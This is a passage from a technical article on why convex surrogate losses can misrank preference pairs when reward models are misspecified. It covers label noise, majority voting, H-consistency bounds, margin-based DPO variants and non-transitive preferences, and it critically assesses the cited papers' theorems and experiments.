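Using only the first feature ranks all four pairs correctly. But 10% of the labels on the large-margin pair are wrong, and the loss on each wrong label grows with the first weight. If the second weight is zero, the best first weight is about 3, which gives the other pairs a score difference of only 0.15, compared with the best value of 2.2 for a pair with a 90–10 label split. Raising the second weight increases the puller's score difference five times as fast as it decreases each penalizer's. Training therefore raises the second weight to about 3.5, above the first weight of about 2.9, which makes both penalizers' score differences negative and ranks those pairs incorrectly.

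This example belongs to the optimally predictable case. Even with the flips, 90% of annotators rank each pair correctly, so the class still contains a perfect ranker. Its error rate on the labels is 10%, while the trained model's is 50%.

Long and Servedio explain that a restricted model fails because it must choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses. An unrestricted model avoids this choice by lowering its confidence on each pair separately. Long and Servedio also prove that similar failures occur under two common forms of regularization, early stopping and a fixed limit on the sum of the absolute weights.

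They also tested a version with 21 binary features and 10% flipped labels, using 100 datasets of 4,000 examples each. Before the flips, an equal vote of all 21 features classifies every example correctly. After 100 rounds of training, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost (exponential loss), 30% for LogitBoost (logistic loss) and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss is linear for negative margins. The losses that grow more slowly did somewhat better, but all three errors were far above the 10% that the equal vote would get. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) finds that, on the same problem, LogitBoost gives large weights to mislabeled large-margin examples and pullers during training, and a small weight to each penalizer.

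### Is the loss or the class at fault?

Many later papers concluded that convex losses fail under noise. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, attribute the failure to the linear class instead. They show that the failure Long and Servedio proved also affects proper losses that treat the two labels asymmetrically. They also give a boosting algorithm that can train several kinds of model. With the same convex losses, it fails on Long and Servedio's data when it trains linear classifiers, but learns the optimal predictor at any noise rate below one half when it trains decision trees or nearest-neighbor models.

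Both accounts are correct, because the failure requires both a convex loss and a restrictive class. The direct remedy is to enlarge the class, if the architecture and the data allow it. Otherwise, a developer can try a different loss, such as the ramp loss, or different labels.

A convex loss can resist label noise and still produce a poor classifier. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − u, is the hinge loss without its flat part. Randomly flipping labels only rescales its expected value, so with a limit on the length of the weight vector, noise does not change the minimizer. But Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, find noise-free, perfectly separable data on which this minimizer misclassifies half the data. Its weights point along the average of the label times the input, the same average that fixes the sign of w in the one-feature example. In that average, a few inputs with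 large features outweigh the half of the data with small features.

### A perfect ranker in the class is not enough

In Long and Servedio's example, the trained weights are still loosely related to the right ones. Cheng and Duchi prove that the two can be almost perpendicular. With linear scores, for any nonnegative calibrated convex loss, any weight vector θ* and any ε > 0, there is a distribution on which θ* ranks every pair as the majority does, but every minimizer of the surrogate has a higher error than θ* and makes an angle with it whose cosine is at most ε in absolute value.

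The construction for the logistic loss sets θ* = (1, 0), so the majority preference depends only on the first feature. Two equally common pairs make up almost all of the data.

- The first pair has feature differences (1/6, 0), and two thirds of annotators prefer the first response.
- The second pair has feature differences (−1/12, 1/β), where β is a large number, and two thirds prefer the second response.

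The best score differences are log 2 and −log 2, or about ±0.69. A multiple of θ* gives both pairs the correct sign, but the second score is always half the size of the first, so it cannot match both values. The weights log 2 × (6, −β/2) match both exactly and so minimize the surrogate, but they use an irrelevant feature to correct the probabilities. For β = 120, these weights are about (4.2, −41.6), which is 84 degrees away from θ*.

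So far both directions rank both pairs correctly. Cheng and Duchi therefore add a small share δ of pairs with standard Gaussian features, whose majority preference depends only on the sign of the first feature. These pairs make θ* the only optimal direction, and the tilted weights misrank nearly half of them.

The result is therefore much stronger evidence of misdirected weights than of high error. Matching the two main pairs exactly lowers the logistic risk by only about 0.005 compared with the best multiple of θ*, while the tilted weights incur a logistic loss of about 15 on an average Gaussian pair. For β = 120, the tilted weights have lower overall risk only if fewer than about one pair in 2,500 is Gaussian, so their excess error on the training distribution is at most about 0.02 percentage points. Long and Servedio's example is better evidence that error can be high in the optimally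 predictable case. The misdirected weights would do serious harm if the model were later applied mainly to pairs like the Gaussian ones, where its error would be about 47%.

### Majority voting

Cheng and Duchi address this problem by collecting m independent labels for every item, keeping only the majority vote and minimizing the same surrogate loss on the result. If a linear score can predict the data optimally, the minimizer's error approaches the lowest possible error as m grows, and the minimizer's direction approaches that of θ*.

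Their more general theorem covers any number of outcomes. Its main conditions are that the class contains a perfect predictor, that exact ties have probability zero, and that multiplying any function in the class by a positive number gives another function in the class. A reward network with a linear, unregularized last layer meets this scaling condition. The loss must also be consistent for unrestricted models and approach zero as the margin grows.

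This follows from the scaling argument for clean labels. As m grows, the majority vote on each pair settles on the true majority, so the labels become nearly deterministic and an optimally predictable problem becomes nearly realizable. Scaling up the perfect ranker then brings its surrogate risk close to zero, and any model with a risk that low must misrank few pairs.

In the four-pair example with γ = 0.05, taking the majority of three labels per pair lowers the label error rate from 10% to 2.8%. The logistic loss is then lowest at weights of about (23.9, 3.1), which rank all four pairs correctly. With γ = 0.02, three labels are too few but five are enough. No fixed number of labels works for every distribution, because Long and Servedio's theorem applies to any positive noise rate, including the rate that remains after the majority vote.

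Close calls need many more labels. If annotators split 60–40, the majority of five labels is right only 68% of the time, and about 100 labels are needed to reach 98%. Cheng and Duchi acknowledge that relying on a limit in m is unsatisfying. They give an inequality for finite m in the unrestricted setting, but it is loose. For the squared hinge loss without a limit on close calls, even with 65,536 labels per item, the inequality gives no information about excess errors below about 4 percentage points.

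Their experiment on restricted classes uses synthetic data with three classes and two features. The labels follow a logistic model for small scores, but beyond a radius of 3 the scores shrink to a tenth of their size. They fitted an ordinary logistic model to majority votes of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 labels per item, with 100 trials for each. One version fixed the number of items at 10,000. The other fixed the total number of labels at 640,000, which left 625 items when each had 1,024 labels. The results agree with the theory that the fitted rule approaches the optimal one as the number of labels per item grows. The experiment tests a wrong link function with three outcomes, but it doesn't test a reward model trained on pairs.

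Voting also discards information. A 60–40 pair and a 99–1 pair end up with the same label, and the fitted weights grow without limit as m increases, so the scores no longer measure how strong a preference is. Cheng and Duchi note that if the model can represent the uncertainty in the labels, using every label separately is statistically more efficient. Aggregation therefore protects against a misspecified model, but a developer with a fixed labeling budget can then collect fewer distinct pairs.

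### Where voting does not help

Majority voting can't fix the one-feature example. All annotators already agree on every pair, so a vote of any size gives the same labels, and the logistic loss is still lowest at w ≈ −1.2. The theorem does not apply because no value of w ranks every pair correctly. The failure comes from the size of the feature differences, which voting does not change.

When annotators disagree and the class is agnostic, majority voting can correct the sign of θ, but not always. In the earlier example with three responses and equally spaced scores, the convex losses and the 0-1 loss favored opposite signs of θ when a–b comparisons made up between 57% and 65% of the data. With unlimited votes per pair, every majority counts fully, however small, and the sign favored by the convex losses switches at 60%. Voting therefore gives the right sign at 62%, where single labels give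 the wrong one, but both give the wrong sign at 58%.

### How contrived are the examples?

Researchers designed these distributions to make the losses fail, and some evidence suggests that the losses do better on ordinary data. Long and Servedio (2021) acknowledge that other researchers found reasonable accuracy on natural data with the unhinged loss, even though it has the same kind of worst case. They relate this to its similarity to naive Bayes, a simple classifier that often works well. Cheng and Duchi cite a result that with two outcomes and standard Gaussian features, the logistic minimizer points in the right direction even if the true link function is not logistic. Their own counterexample needs features concentrated on two carefully chosen points.

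The one-feature example fails under less unusual conditions. The preferred response must usually have slightly more of some feature and occasionally much less. Length could behave this way if annotators like a little extra detail but reject long, repetitive answers. Any feature with a skewed distribution could cause the same failure, because a convex loss responds to the average difference, while the 0-1 loss depends on which sign is more common.

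Long and Servedio's example also has a plausible counterpart in preference data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators should almost never mislabel a pair whose responses differ greatly in quality. If they sometimes click the wrong button or stop paying attention, they will mislabel these easy pairs much more often than the model predicts. The easy pairs then limit the weights on the features that distinguish their responses, just as the large-margin pair does in Long and Servedio's example.

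Whether such data cause a failure depends on which other features the model can represent. A network that also detects repetition can penalize the rambling answers directly and keep a positive weight on length. The risk is therefore greater for a small reward head on frozen features than for a large network trained end to end. But a large network may still lack the relevant feature, or have too few examples to learn it.

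A reward model with many features may have the wrong sign on one of them and lose a few points of accuracy on pairs where that feature decides the ranking. This is a more realistic danger than a model that misranks 90% of its training pairs, which a developer would notice. The experiments in these papers use synthetic data, so they do not show how often this happens in real preference datasets. A developer can check for it by looking for weight changes that raise the training loss but lower the pairwise error.

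## Guarantees stated for the model class actually used: H-consistency bounds

The classical theorem compares a model with every possible function, but a developer with a fixed architecture would rather know how far a model is from the best one the architecture can represent. Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced H-consistency bounds in 2022 to answer that question, and Zhong's *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) develops the theory at length. H now stands for the hypothesis class, and R\*(H) and R\*_φ(H) are the lowest pairwise error and the lowest surrogate risk within the class.

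In its simplest form, an H-consistency bound is an inequality

R(f) − R\*(H) ≤ Γ(R_φ(f) − R\*_φ(H))

that holds for every f in H, where Γ is a non-decreasing function. If Γ(0) = 0 and Γ is continuous at zero, then a model that reaches the lowest surrogate risk in its class also has the lowest error in its class. Realizable H-consistency promises this only in the limit and only when zero loss is possible. The inequality would also cover imperfectly trained models and annotators who disagree.

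The one-feature example, in which a reward model scores responses by length alone, rules out such an inequality for linear models. At w ≈ −1.2, the excess logistic risk within the class is zero, but the model's error is 90% and the best error in the class is 10%, so Γ(0) would have to be at least 0.8. Researchers therefore add a correction term for each loss.

### The minimizability gap

On a given pair, let C\*_φ(H) be the lowest expected loss that any member of the class can reach on that pair alone. Different pairs may use different members. The minimizability gap is

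M_φ(H) = R\*_φ(H) − E[C\*_φ(H)],

where E averages over pairs. The gap M(H) for the 0-1 loss has the same definition. Neither gap can be negative, because one function that must handle all pairs cannot do better than a separate choice for each.

In the one-feature example, annotators agree on every pair, and for any single pair some w ranks it correctly by as large a margin as we like. The logistic loss on each pair alone can therefore be made arbitrarily close to zero, so the gap equals the lowest attainable logistic risk, about 0.68. The gap for the 0-1 loss is 0.1.

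The gap is zero if one member of the class is best on every pair. Mohri and Zhong prove that this holds for the logistic loss if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the class contains the true reward, which is the well-specified case. Under misspecification the gap is usually positive. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) describes it as an inherent quantity of the class and the distribution that training cannot reduce. Developers can't easily measure it either, because calculating it requires the preference probability of every pair.

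The gap is at most the approximation term and can be much smaller. Suppose a reward network's scores lie between 0 and 1, each prompt has one pair of responses, annotators are unanimous, and the network can give 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every other. No score difference exceeds 1, so the lowest logistic risk in the class is log(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.31. An unrestricted model could approach zero risk, so the approximation term is also 0.31. For an excess logistic risk of that size, the classical theorem guarantees only that the excess error is at most about 75 percentage points. The gap, however, is zero, because the same function is the best in the class on every pair.

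### Deriving a bound

Some model classes can give any single pair any score difference. Linear reward models with no limit on their weights are an example, provided that no two responses have identical features. For such a class, as before, ranking a pair against the majority adds θ, the majority's lead, to the expected 0-1 loss and at least θ²/2 to the expected logistic loss. The excess 0-1 loss on every pair is therefore at most the square root of twice the excess logistic loss. Because the square root is concave, the average of the roots is at most the root of the average, so the same bound holds for the losses averaged over all pairs. The average excess 0-1 loss is R(f) − E[C\*(H)], which equals R(f) − R\*(H) + M(H) by the definition of the gap. The same substitution works for the logistic loss.

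The result is

R(f) − R\*(H) + M(H) ≤ √(2[R_φ(f) − R\*_φ(H) + M_φ(H)]).

Only the last step differs from the classical proof, which assumed that one function could be best on every pair. For this class, the new inequality is equivalent to the classical one because any single pair can receive any score difference. E[C\*_φ(H)] is therefore the unrestricted minimum, the gap equals the approximation term, and the brac
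keted term is the excess risk over all functions. An H-consistency bound adds information only when the class also limits the scores on individual pairs, as in the example with scores between 0 and 1.

Such limits change Γ. For linear classifiers with a constant term of size at most B, Zhong derives Γ(t) = t/min(B, 1) for the hinge loss. B matters because when an input's features are all zero, its score equals the constant term, which must lie between −B and B. With B = 0.1, an excess hinge risk of 0.02 allows an excess error of up to 0.2.

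### What perfect training leaves

Let ε be the excess surrogate risk within the class. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, use the concavity of Γ to separate what training can improve from what it cannot:

R(f) − R\*(H) ≤ Γ(ε) + Γ(M_φ(H)) − M(H).

More data and better optimization reduce only ε. A perfect surrogate minimizer is left with Γ(M_φ(H)) − M(H), which under misspecification is usually positive.

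In the one-feature example, the square-root bound limits the trained model's error to √(2 × 0.68) ≈ 1.16, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The exact transforms give slightly tighter limits of 99.6% for the logistic loss, 98.5% for the squared loss and 94.5% for the hinge loss. The model's actual error is 90% under all three losses, so even a sharper proof could not lower these limits below 90%.

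The growth-rate paper also proves that Γ behaves like a square root near zero for convex losses that are twice continuously differentiable, with nonzero slope and curvature at zero. For piecewise-linear losses such as the hinge, Γ is linear. Since the usual smooth losses share the same rate, Mao and colleagues identify the minimizability gap as the main difference between them. *Beyond Tsybakov* (Mohri and Zhong, 2025) obtains rates between the square root and the linear one under a weaker condition than the earlier limit on close calls. This condition concerns how a given model differs from the best possible classifier. A better rate can shrink Γ(M_φ(H)), but it doesn't change the minimizability gap itself.

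### Responses the model can barely tell apart

Zhong's bounds for linear classifiers depend on the constant term, which cancels when a reward model subtracts one score from another. If the weights are also limited, two responses with nearly the same features receive nearly the same score under any allowed weights. Mao, Mohri and Zhong concluded in *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates* (2023) that pairwise ranking has no meaningful H-consistency bounds for most classes in use, including linear models and neural networks.

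Mohri and Zhong carry this result over to reward models and DPO. They make three assumptions about the class:

- It contains the zero function, which gives every response a score of 0.
- It is regular, meaning that for any pair and either label, some member ranks the pair as labeled.
- It is equicontinuous. They use the word in an unusual sense: for every ε > 0 there is a pair on which every member's score difference is smaller than ε.

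Their theorem states that if a non-decreasing function Γ, continuous at zero, satisfies the bound with both gaps for every member of the class and every distribution, then Γ(t) is at least 1 for every t ≥ 0. Such a bound is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1.

The proof uses data consisting of a single pair, on which no member of the class reaches a score difference of ε and every annotator prefers the second response. Because there is only one pair, both gaps are zero. Some member ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest error in the class is 0. The zero function produces a tie, which Mohri and Zhong count as a vote for the first response, so its error is 1. The zero function's surrogate risk is φ(0), and no member can get below φ(ε). The bound therefore requires 1 ≤ Γ(φ(0) − φ(ε)). As ε shrinks to zero, so does φ(0) − φ(ε), and the continuity of Γ gives Γ(0) ≥ 1.

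For ε = 0.01, the zero function's excess logistic risk is only 0.005, but its error is 100%. This example does not depend on how ties are counted, because a function that ranks the pair wrongly by less than ε would also work.

### The order in which the proof chooses things

The proof fixes the class first, then chooses a distribution on a new pair for each ε. This rules out a single function Γ that works for all distributions, but it doesn't show that training fails on any particular one. On each of these single-pair distributions, the surrogate minimizer ranks the pair correctly, and so does any model with small enough excess risk. The one-feature example is a stronger failure because the exact minimizer is wrong on a fixed distribution.

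Mohri and Zhong overstate the theorem when they write, in a summary for general readers, that a model can look flawless by the surrogate loss and still put responses in the wrong order. In the proof, the logistic loss stays near 0.69, the value for a tie, and a developer seeing this would conclude that the model had learned nothing. A logistic loss close to zero does guarantee a low error. For example, an average loss of 0.01 means that the model misranks at most 1.4% of pairs.

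The same paper also proves that if the data consist of finitely many pairs with unanimous labels, and the class can rank them all correctly and scale its scores up without limit, then driving the logistic loss to zero drives the ranking error to zero. This is the scaling argument for clean labels again. The negative theorem, however, requires an equicontinuous class. A regular class that can scale its scores without limit can reach any score difference on any pair, so it is not equicontinuous. Mohri and Zhong nonetheless attribute both unlimited scaling and equicontinuity to language models. Limits on the weights would make the negative theorem more relevant. Even then, there are only finitely many responses of bounded length over a finite vocabulary, so the smallest attainable score difference is positive, although it may be too small to give a useful bound.

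Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, instead let the model abstain, at a cost c, on any pair whose inputs lie within a distance γ of each other. If W is the limit on the weights of a linear model, the hinge loss has Γ(t) = t/min(Wγ, 1), so Wγ plays the role of the constant term. They tested this with an image network that ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures by class number. Without abstention, it misranked 8.33% of pairs. Abstaining on pairs within a distance of 0.7, at a cost of 0.1 each, lowered the average loss to 8.25%, a change smaller than the standard deviation across runs. Their figures for other costs imply that the model abstained on about 7% of pairs and that, without abstention, it had misranked about 11% of those, compared with 8% of the rest. Close pairs were somewhat harder, but the error on them was far below the total failure that the theorem allows.

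### Adding a margin

Mohri and Zhong propose to keep score differences away from zero. Suppose every member of the class separates every pair by at least γ, and on each pair some members reach exactly γ and −γ. Let φ(u) = log(1 + e^(−βu)), and let p be the majority's share on a pair. A model that misranks the pair does so by at least γ, and its expected loss is at least pφ(−γ) + (1 − p)φ(γ). A model with a difference of γ in the right direction has an expected loss of pφ(γ) + (1 − p)φ(−γ). Subtracting gives (2p − 1)(φ(−γ) − φ(γ)), and for the logistic loss φ(−γ) − φ(γ) is exactly βγ. Averaging over pairs, they obtain

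R(f) − R\*(H) + M(H) ≤ (1/(βγ)) · [R_φ(f) − R\*_φ(H) + M_φ(H)].

This bound is linear, whereas the earlier one had a square root, but it still contains the minimizability gap. Few models satisfy its condition. If a continuous network prefers y for one prompt and y′ for another, and the prompt can vary continuously between the two, the score difference must be zero for some prompt in between. As Mohri and Zhong acknowledge, the result strictly applies only to models with fixed global preferences or discontinuous outputs, such as decision trees.

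They therefore move the margin into the loss and minimize φ(u − γ), so that a pair ranked correctly by less than γ still incurs a substantial loss. Writing R_γ, M_γ and C\*_γ for the risk, the gap and the lowest loss on a single pair under the shifted loss, their bound is

R(f) − R\*(H) + M(H) ≤ (1/φ(−γ)) · [R_γ(f) − R\*_γ(H) + M_γ(H)] + A_γ(H),

where A_γ(H) = E[C\*_γ(H)]/φ(−γ) − E[C\*(H)] is the price of demanding a margin.

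Substituting the definitions of the gaps cancels almost everything and leaves R(f) ≤ R_γ(f)/φ(−γ). This only restates that a misranked pair has a loss of at least φ(−γ). It is the same kind of crude upper bound that the classical theory was developed to improve, and it also holds for γ = 0, so it does not support the paper's claim that a margin is necessary for consistency. The shifted loss is also continuous and non-increasing, so the single-pair proof applies to it too. On that pair, A_γ(H) is close to 1, and the new bound is as uninformative as the old one.

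Margins do not repair the one-feature example either. At w = 0, a logistic loss with margin γ multiplies each pair's pull on the weight by σ(γ), which lies between ½ and 1 for any non-negative margin. Before this scaling, the common pairs pull w upwards by 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the rare pairs pull it downwards by 0.1. Even if only the rare pairs' pull were halved, it would still be larger, at 0.05 against 0.045. Any choice of non-negative margins, equal or not, therefore leaves the weight with the wrong sign. For the exponential loss, a uniform margin has no effect in any example, because it multiplies the whole loss by e^γ.

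### Margins that depend on the pair

A uniform margin asks the model to separate two paraphrases as widely as a good answer and a bad one. Mohri and Zhong replace it with a margin proportional to a distance Δ(y, y′), for instance one minus the cosine similarity of the two responses' embeddings. With u as the label times the difference in log-ratios between policy and reference policy, their structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) minimizes

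−log σ(βu − τΔ(y, y′)),

where τ sets the size of the margins. They describe this as relaxing the constraint on similar pairs. That is true in comparison with SimPO, a variant of DPO with a fixed margin. Ordinary DPO has no margin (τ = 0), so SA-DPO can only add to its demands. The theorem they offer in support concerns a different loss, in which each pair's term is divided by φ(−τΔ(y, y′)). The training objective leaves out that division.

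### Do heavier tails help?

Mohri and Zhong also rank losses by how fast they grow on badly misranked pairs. Suppose no score difference in the class can exceed K, and the loss uses a margin γ larger than K. A model that ranks every pair correctly by K then still has a positive loss, and the bound on its error, R_γ(f)/φ(−γ), equals φ(K − γ)/φ(−γ). A smaller ratio means a tighter bound. With K = 1 and γ = 2, the ratio is 0.67 for the hinge loss, 0.62 for the logistic, 0.44 for the squared hinge and 0.30 for the cubic hinge, max(0, 1 − u)³. For a bounded loss, the ratio approaches 1 as γ grows. They conclude that losses with heavier tails give strictly better guarantees for models with limited capacity.

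The calculation assumes that annotators are unanimous. If they split 70 to 30 on a pair and the model's scores are unlimited, the lowest possible error on that pair is 30%. The same bound is at least 60% for the hinge loss, 84% for the squared hinge and 88% for the cubic hinge, whatever the margin, which reverses the order of the three losses. Ben-David and colleagues' worst-case results for linear classes also favor losses that grow slowly. The cubic hinge is convex and calibrated, so it selects the wrong sign in the one-feature example, as the other losses do.

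Mohri and Zhong place IPO's squared loss beside the squared hinge, but it does not meet the conditions of their theorems. The theorems require a non-increasing loss, and (u − μ)² increases once u exceeds the target μ. The inequality R(f) ≤ R_γ(f)/φ(−γ) still holds, since (u − μ)² is at least μ² for any misranked pair. But a pair ranked correctly by more than 2μ has a higher loss than a tie, so if a class cannot produce score differences near μ, a model in it can rank every pair correctly and still have a high IPO loss.

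### The experiments

In a synonym test, Mohri and Zhong fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama-3-8B on 100 synthetic pairs of responses that had the same meaning but slightly different wording. Over five runs, DPO ended with a loss of 0.170 and SA-DPO with 0.003. They interpret this as DPO stalling because it forces a margin on synonyms. The two losses come from different formulas, but that difference alone favors DPO, because a model's SA-DPO loss is never lower than its DPO loss. The reported score differences were about 1.7 for DPO and 6.3 for SA-DPO, so SA-DPO separated the synonyms almost four times as far, which is the opposite of what it is meant to do. The test shows that SA-DPO fitted these labels more closely, but gives no reason to think that fitting them was desirable.

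To test the ordering by tails, they trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, with a margin of 1 and a deliberately small number of trainable parameters. After 550 steps, ranking accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. The appendix gives the training settings but doesn't mention a held-out split. No model can agree with 99.7% of fresh labels unless annotators are almost unanimous, so the figure probably measures how well the model fitted its training pairs. A loss that fits nearly every label, including the mistaken ones, is not obviously the better choice for noisy preferences. All three losses also used the same learning rate, even though at a tie the shifted cubic hinge is about 16 times as steep as the shifted logistic loss with β = 1. An adaptive optimizer would offset part of this difference.

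The evaluations on test data are more informative. Mohri and Zhong trained Llama-3-8B on 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings, and Qwen2.5-7B on the smaller DPO-Mix-7k. They split the test pairs into distinct and ambiguous halves at the median semantic distance. The table gives the average ranking accuracy over five runs.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
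| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous 20% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, ambiguous | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO is about two points better than DPO on the main splits and about one point better than SimPO, with standard deviations of 0.6 points or less. The comparison with SimPO is reasonably fair, because Mohri and Zhong chose SimPO's margin of 0.7 on validation data and set τ so that SA-DPO's average margin was the same. But SimPO also drops the reference policy, and they don't report a run of DPO with a uniform margin, which would have isolated the benefit of adapting the margin.

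SA-DPO's 11-point gain over DPO on the most ambiguous pairs is surprising given its gain of less than two points on the ambiguous half as a whole. If the most ambiguous pairs are a fifth of the test set and all lie in that half, accuracy on the other ambiguous pairs would be about 80% for DPO, 77% for SimPO and 76% for SA-DPO. If they are only a fifth of the ambiguous half, the three methods would be about equally accurate on the rest. In both cases, SA-DPO's advantage among ambiguous pairs comes entirely from the most ambiguous ones.

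Mohri and Zhong also compared the Qwen models' responses to 200 prompts. PairRM, a trained preference model, preferred SA-DPO's responses to DPO's 58.5% of the time. For a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 65%.

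## When no scalar reward reproduces the preferences

The reward models that misranked pairs in the earlier examples had one or two weights, and a larger network could have avoided their mistakes. But a network of any size still gives each response a single number, so even a reward model with unlimited capacity, unlimited data and perfect training can rank two responses against the majority.

### The sum around a triangle

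Let A, B and C be three responses to the same prompt. A single reward can match all three preference probabilities only if the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero, because the corresponding score differences always do.

Wills and colleagues call this sum the curl and prove the converse. If the curl is zero for every three responses, we can choose any response y₀ and score each response by its log-odds against y₀. The difference between the scores of y and y′ is then the log-odds of y against y′. So the Bradley-Terry model holds if and only if the curl is zero for every three responses.

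Cyclic preferences always break this condition, because all three log-odds have the same sign. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The curl is 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08. This can happen even if every annotator is consistent, as when a third of them rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Any single ranking matches at most two of the three majorities, so if the pairs are equally common, it matches at most 56% of labels, compared with 67% for a model that judges each pair separately.

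Transitive preferences can violate the condition too. In the earlier example with three 60% majorities, the curl is 0.41, but the Bradley-Terry fit still ranks every pair correctly. For some other transitive preferences, the fit ranks at least one pair incorrectly.

### A majority winner in second place

Suppose annotators compare all three pairs equally often, with the preferences in the table. The majority prefers A to B, A to C, and B to C. Some scalar rewards produce this order, so the example is optimally predictable. Yet minimizing the logistic loss ranks B above A, with scores of about 0 for B, −0.37 for A and −1.43 for C.

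| Pair | Prefer the first response | Log-odds | Fitted score difference | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% | 0.20 | −0.37 | 41% |
| B and C | 95% | 2.94 | 1.43 | 81% |
| A and C | 60% | 0.41 | 1.06 | 74% |

To see why B comes first, write p_ij for the share of annotators who prefer response i to response j. The derivative of the total logistic loss with respect to the score r_i is the sum over the other responses j of σ(r_i − r_j) − p_ij. At the minimum this sum is zero, so

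Σ_j σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j p_ij.

Each response's predicted win total equals its actual win total. If i has a higher score than k, it has a better predicted chance than k against every third response and a better than even chance against k itself, so its total is higher. The fitted scores therefore rank the responses by average win rate. B wins 70% of its comparisons, A wins 57.5% and C wins 22.5%, so B ranks first even though it loses narrowly to A, because it beats C by a wide margin.

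Voting theorists call the average win rate the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted rewards follow its order when the scores are unrestricted and every pair is equally likely to be compared, even with a penalty on large scores. On the same three pairs, the squared and exponential losses put B first, as the logistic loss does, and the hinge loss gives A and B equal scores.

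The order A, B, C agrees with 70% of labels and the order B, A, C with 66.7%. The loss in accuracy is small, but the second order ranks B first, so a policy trained to maximize a reward with that order would learn to produce B.

Collecting more than a few labels per pair and keeping only the majority vote can correct the order, as the theory of label aggregation predicts for optimally predictable data.

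| Labels per pair | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| 5 | 63.8% | 70.3% | 15.9% |
| 25 | 77.0% | 65.3% | 7.7% |

B still comes first with up to nine annotators per pair, but A comes first with eleven or more. Voting works because it shrinks the advantage B gets from winning by a wide margin. In the cyclic example, the number of annotators makes no difference, because each response still beats one rival as often as it loses to the other.

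### Triangle-curl and the limits of capacity

Wills and colleagues measure how much this restriction hurts DPO. They treat DPO's logistic loss as a surrogate for contextual preference accuracy, which is one minus the pairwise error. They measure misspecification by the triangle-curl I, the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparison pairs.

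In the example, the curl is 0.20 + 2.94 − 0.41 ≈ 2.74. This is larger than the 2.08 in the cyclic example, so the size of the curl does not indicate whether preferences are cyclic.

The upper bound starts from the reward s\* that best fits the log-odds by least squares. It gives each response its average log-odds against a random response. In the example, s\* spreads the curl evenly over the three pairs, so each score difference is off from the log-odds by 2.74/3 ≈ 0.91. The curvature of the logistic loss never exceeds ¼, so an error of e in the log-odds raises the expected loss by at most e²/8, which is 0.104 here. The reward that minimizes the logistic loss has an excess risk of 0.059 relative to the minimum over all functions.

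For a general class of rewards, the lowest excess logistic risk is at most

⅛ · min E[(Δ_s − Δ_s\*)²] + I/24,

where Δ_s is the score difference under a reward s and the minimum is over the class. The first term measures how well the class can approximate s\*, and the second is the cost of using a scalar at all. There is also a lower bound. If all true and predicted preference probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess risk is at least δ²I/6. With δ = 0.05, the lower bound for the example is only about 0.001 (per pair of distinct responses, like the other figures), so the two bounds are a hundredfold apart.

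More capacity reduces only the first term. For networks with ReLU activations, Wills and colleagues bound this term by a constant times (LN)^(−4α/d), where L and N set the depth and width, d is the dimension of the input, and α, at most 1, describes how smooth s\* is. The bound goes to zero as the network grows, but slowly when the input has many dimensions. With d = 1,000 and α = 1, doubling both L and N lowers the bound by about half a percent. Real networks may do much better, since this is a worst case over all functions of that smoothness. Finite data adds an estimation term, which a larger network can increase. Neither network size nor the amount of data affects I/24.

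The triangle-curl is a better guide to wrong probabilities than to wrong rankings. In the example, the square-root inequality converts the upper bound of 0.104 into an accuracy loss of up to 46 percentage points, while the actual loss is 3.3. The lower bound applies only to the logistic risk and cannot rule out a perfect ranking, as the case with three 60% majorities shows. The curl is also hard to measure because it requires the preference probabilities of all three pairs among three responses. A dataset with one pair per prompt contains no such triangles, and Wills and colleagues leave an estimator to future work.

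A coarser representation may hide the conflict, but it can also lose information. A reward model usually computes its score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. Dong and colleagues split the excess logistic risk into an embedding loss, caused by treating different responses as identical, and an agreement cost, caused by preferences that no scalar can match. They prove that a richer embedding never raises their measure of lost information, but tends to expose more cycles.

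With unlimited data and a free choice of score head, a coarser embedding can't achieve a lower total of embedding loss and agreement cost than a richer one, because the head can ignore the extra detail. In the cyclic example, an embedding that separates all three responses has no embedding loss and an agreement cost of 0.057. One that merges A and C has an embedding loss of 0.057 and no agreement cost, so the total is the same. In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total at an intermediate embedding size. If each embedding contains the information in the smaller ones, as their theory assumes, such a minimum must come from how they fitted the rewards and not from the preferences.

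### Which pairs the annotators see

A response's win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose a policy generates both responses in each pair independently, and writes C with probability c. The argument about total wins still works if we weight each opponent by how often it appears. A then has a higher win rate than B only if 0.05(1 − c) > 0.35c, which means C makes up less than an eighth of the responses. The order of A and B therefore depends on how often the policy writes a third response that is worse than both. If B is ahead and the policy then improves and stops writing C, new comparisons from the same annotators will put A ahead.

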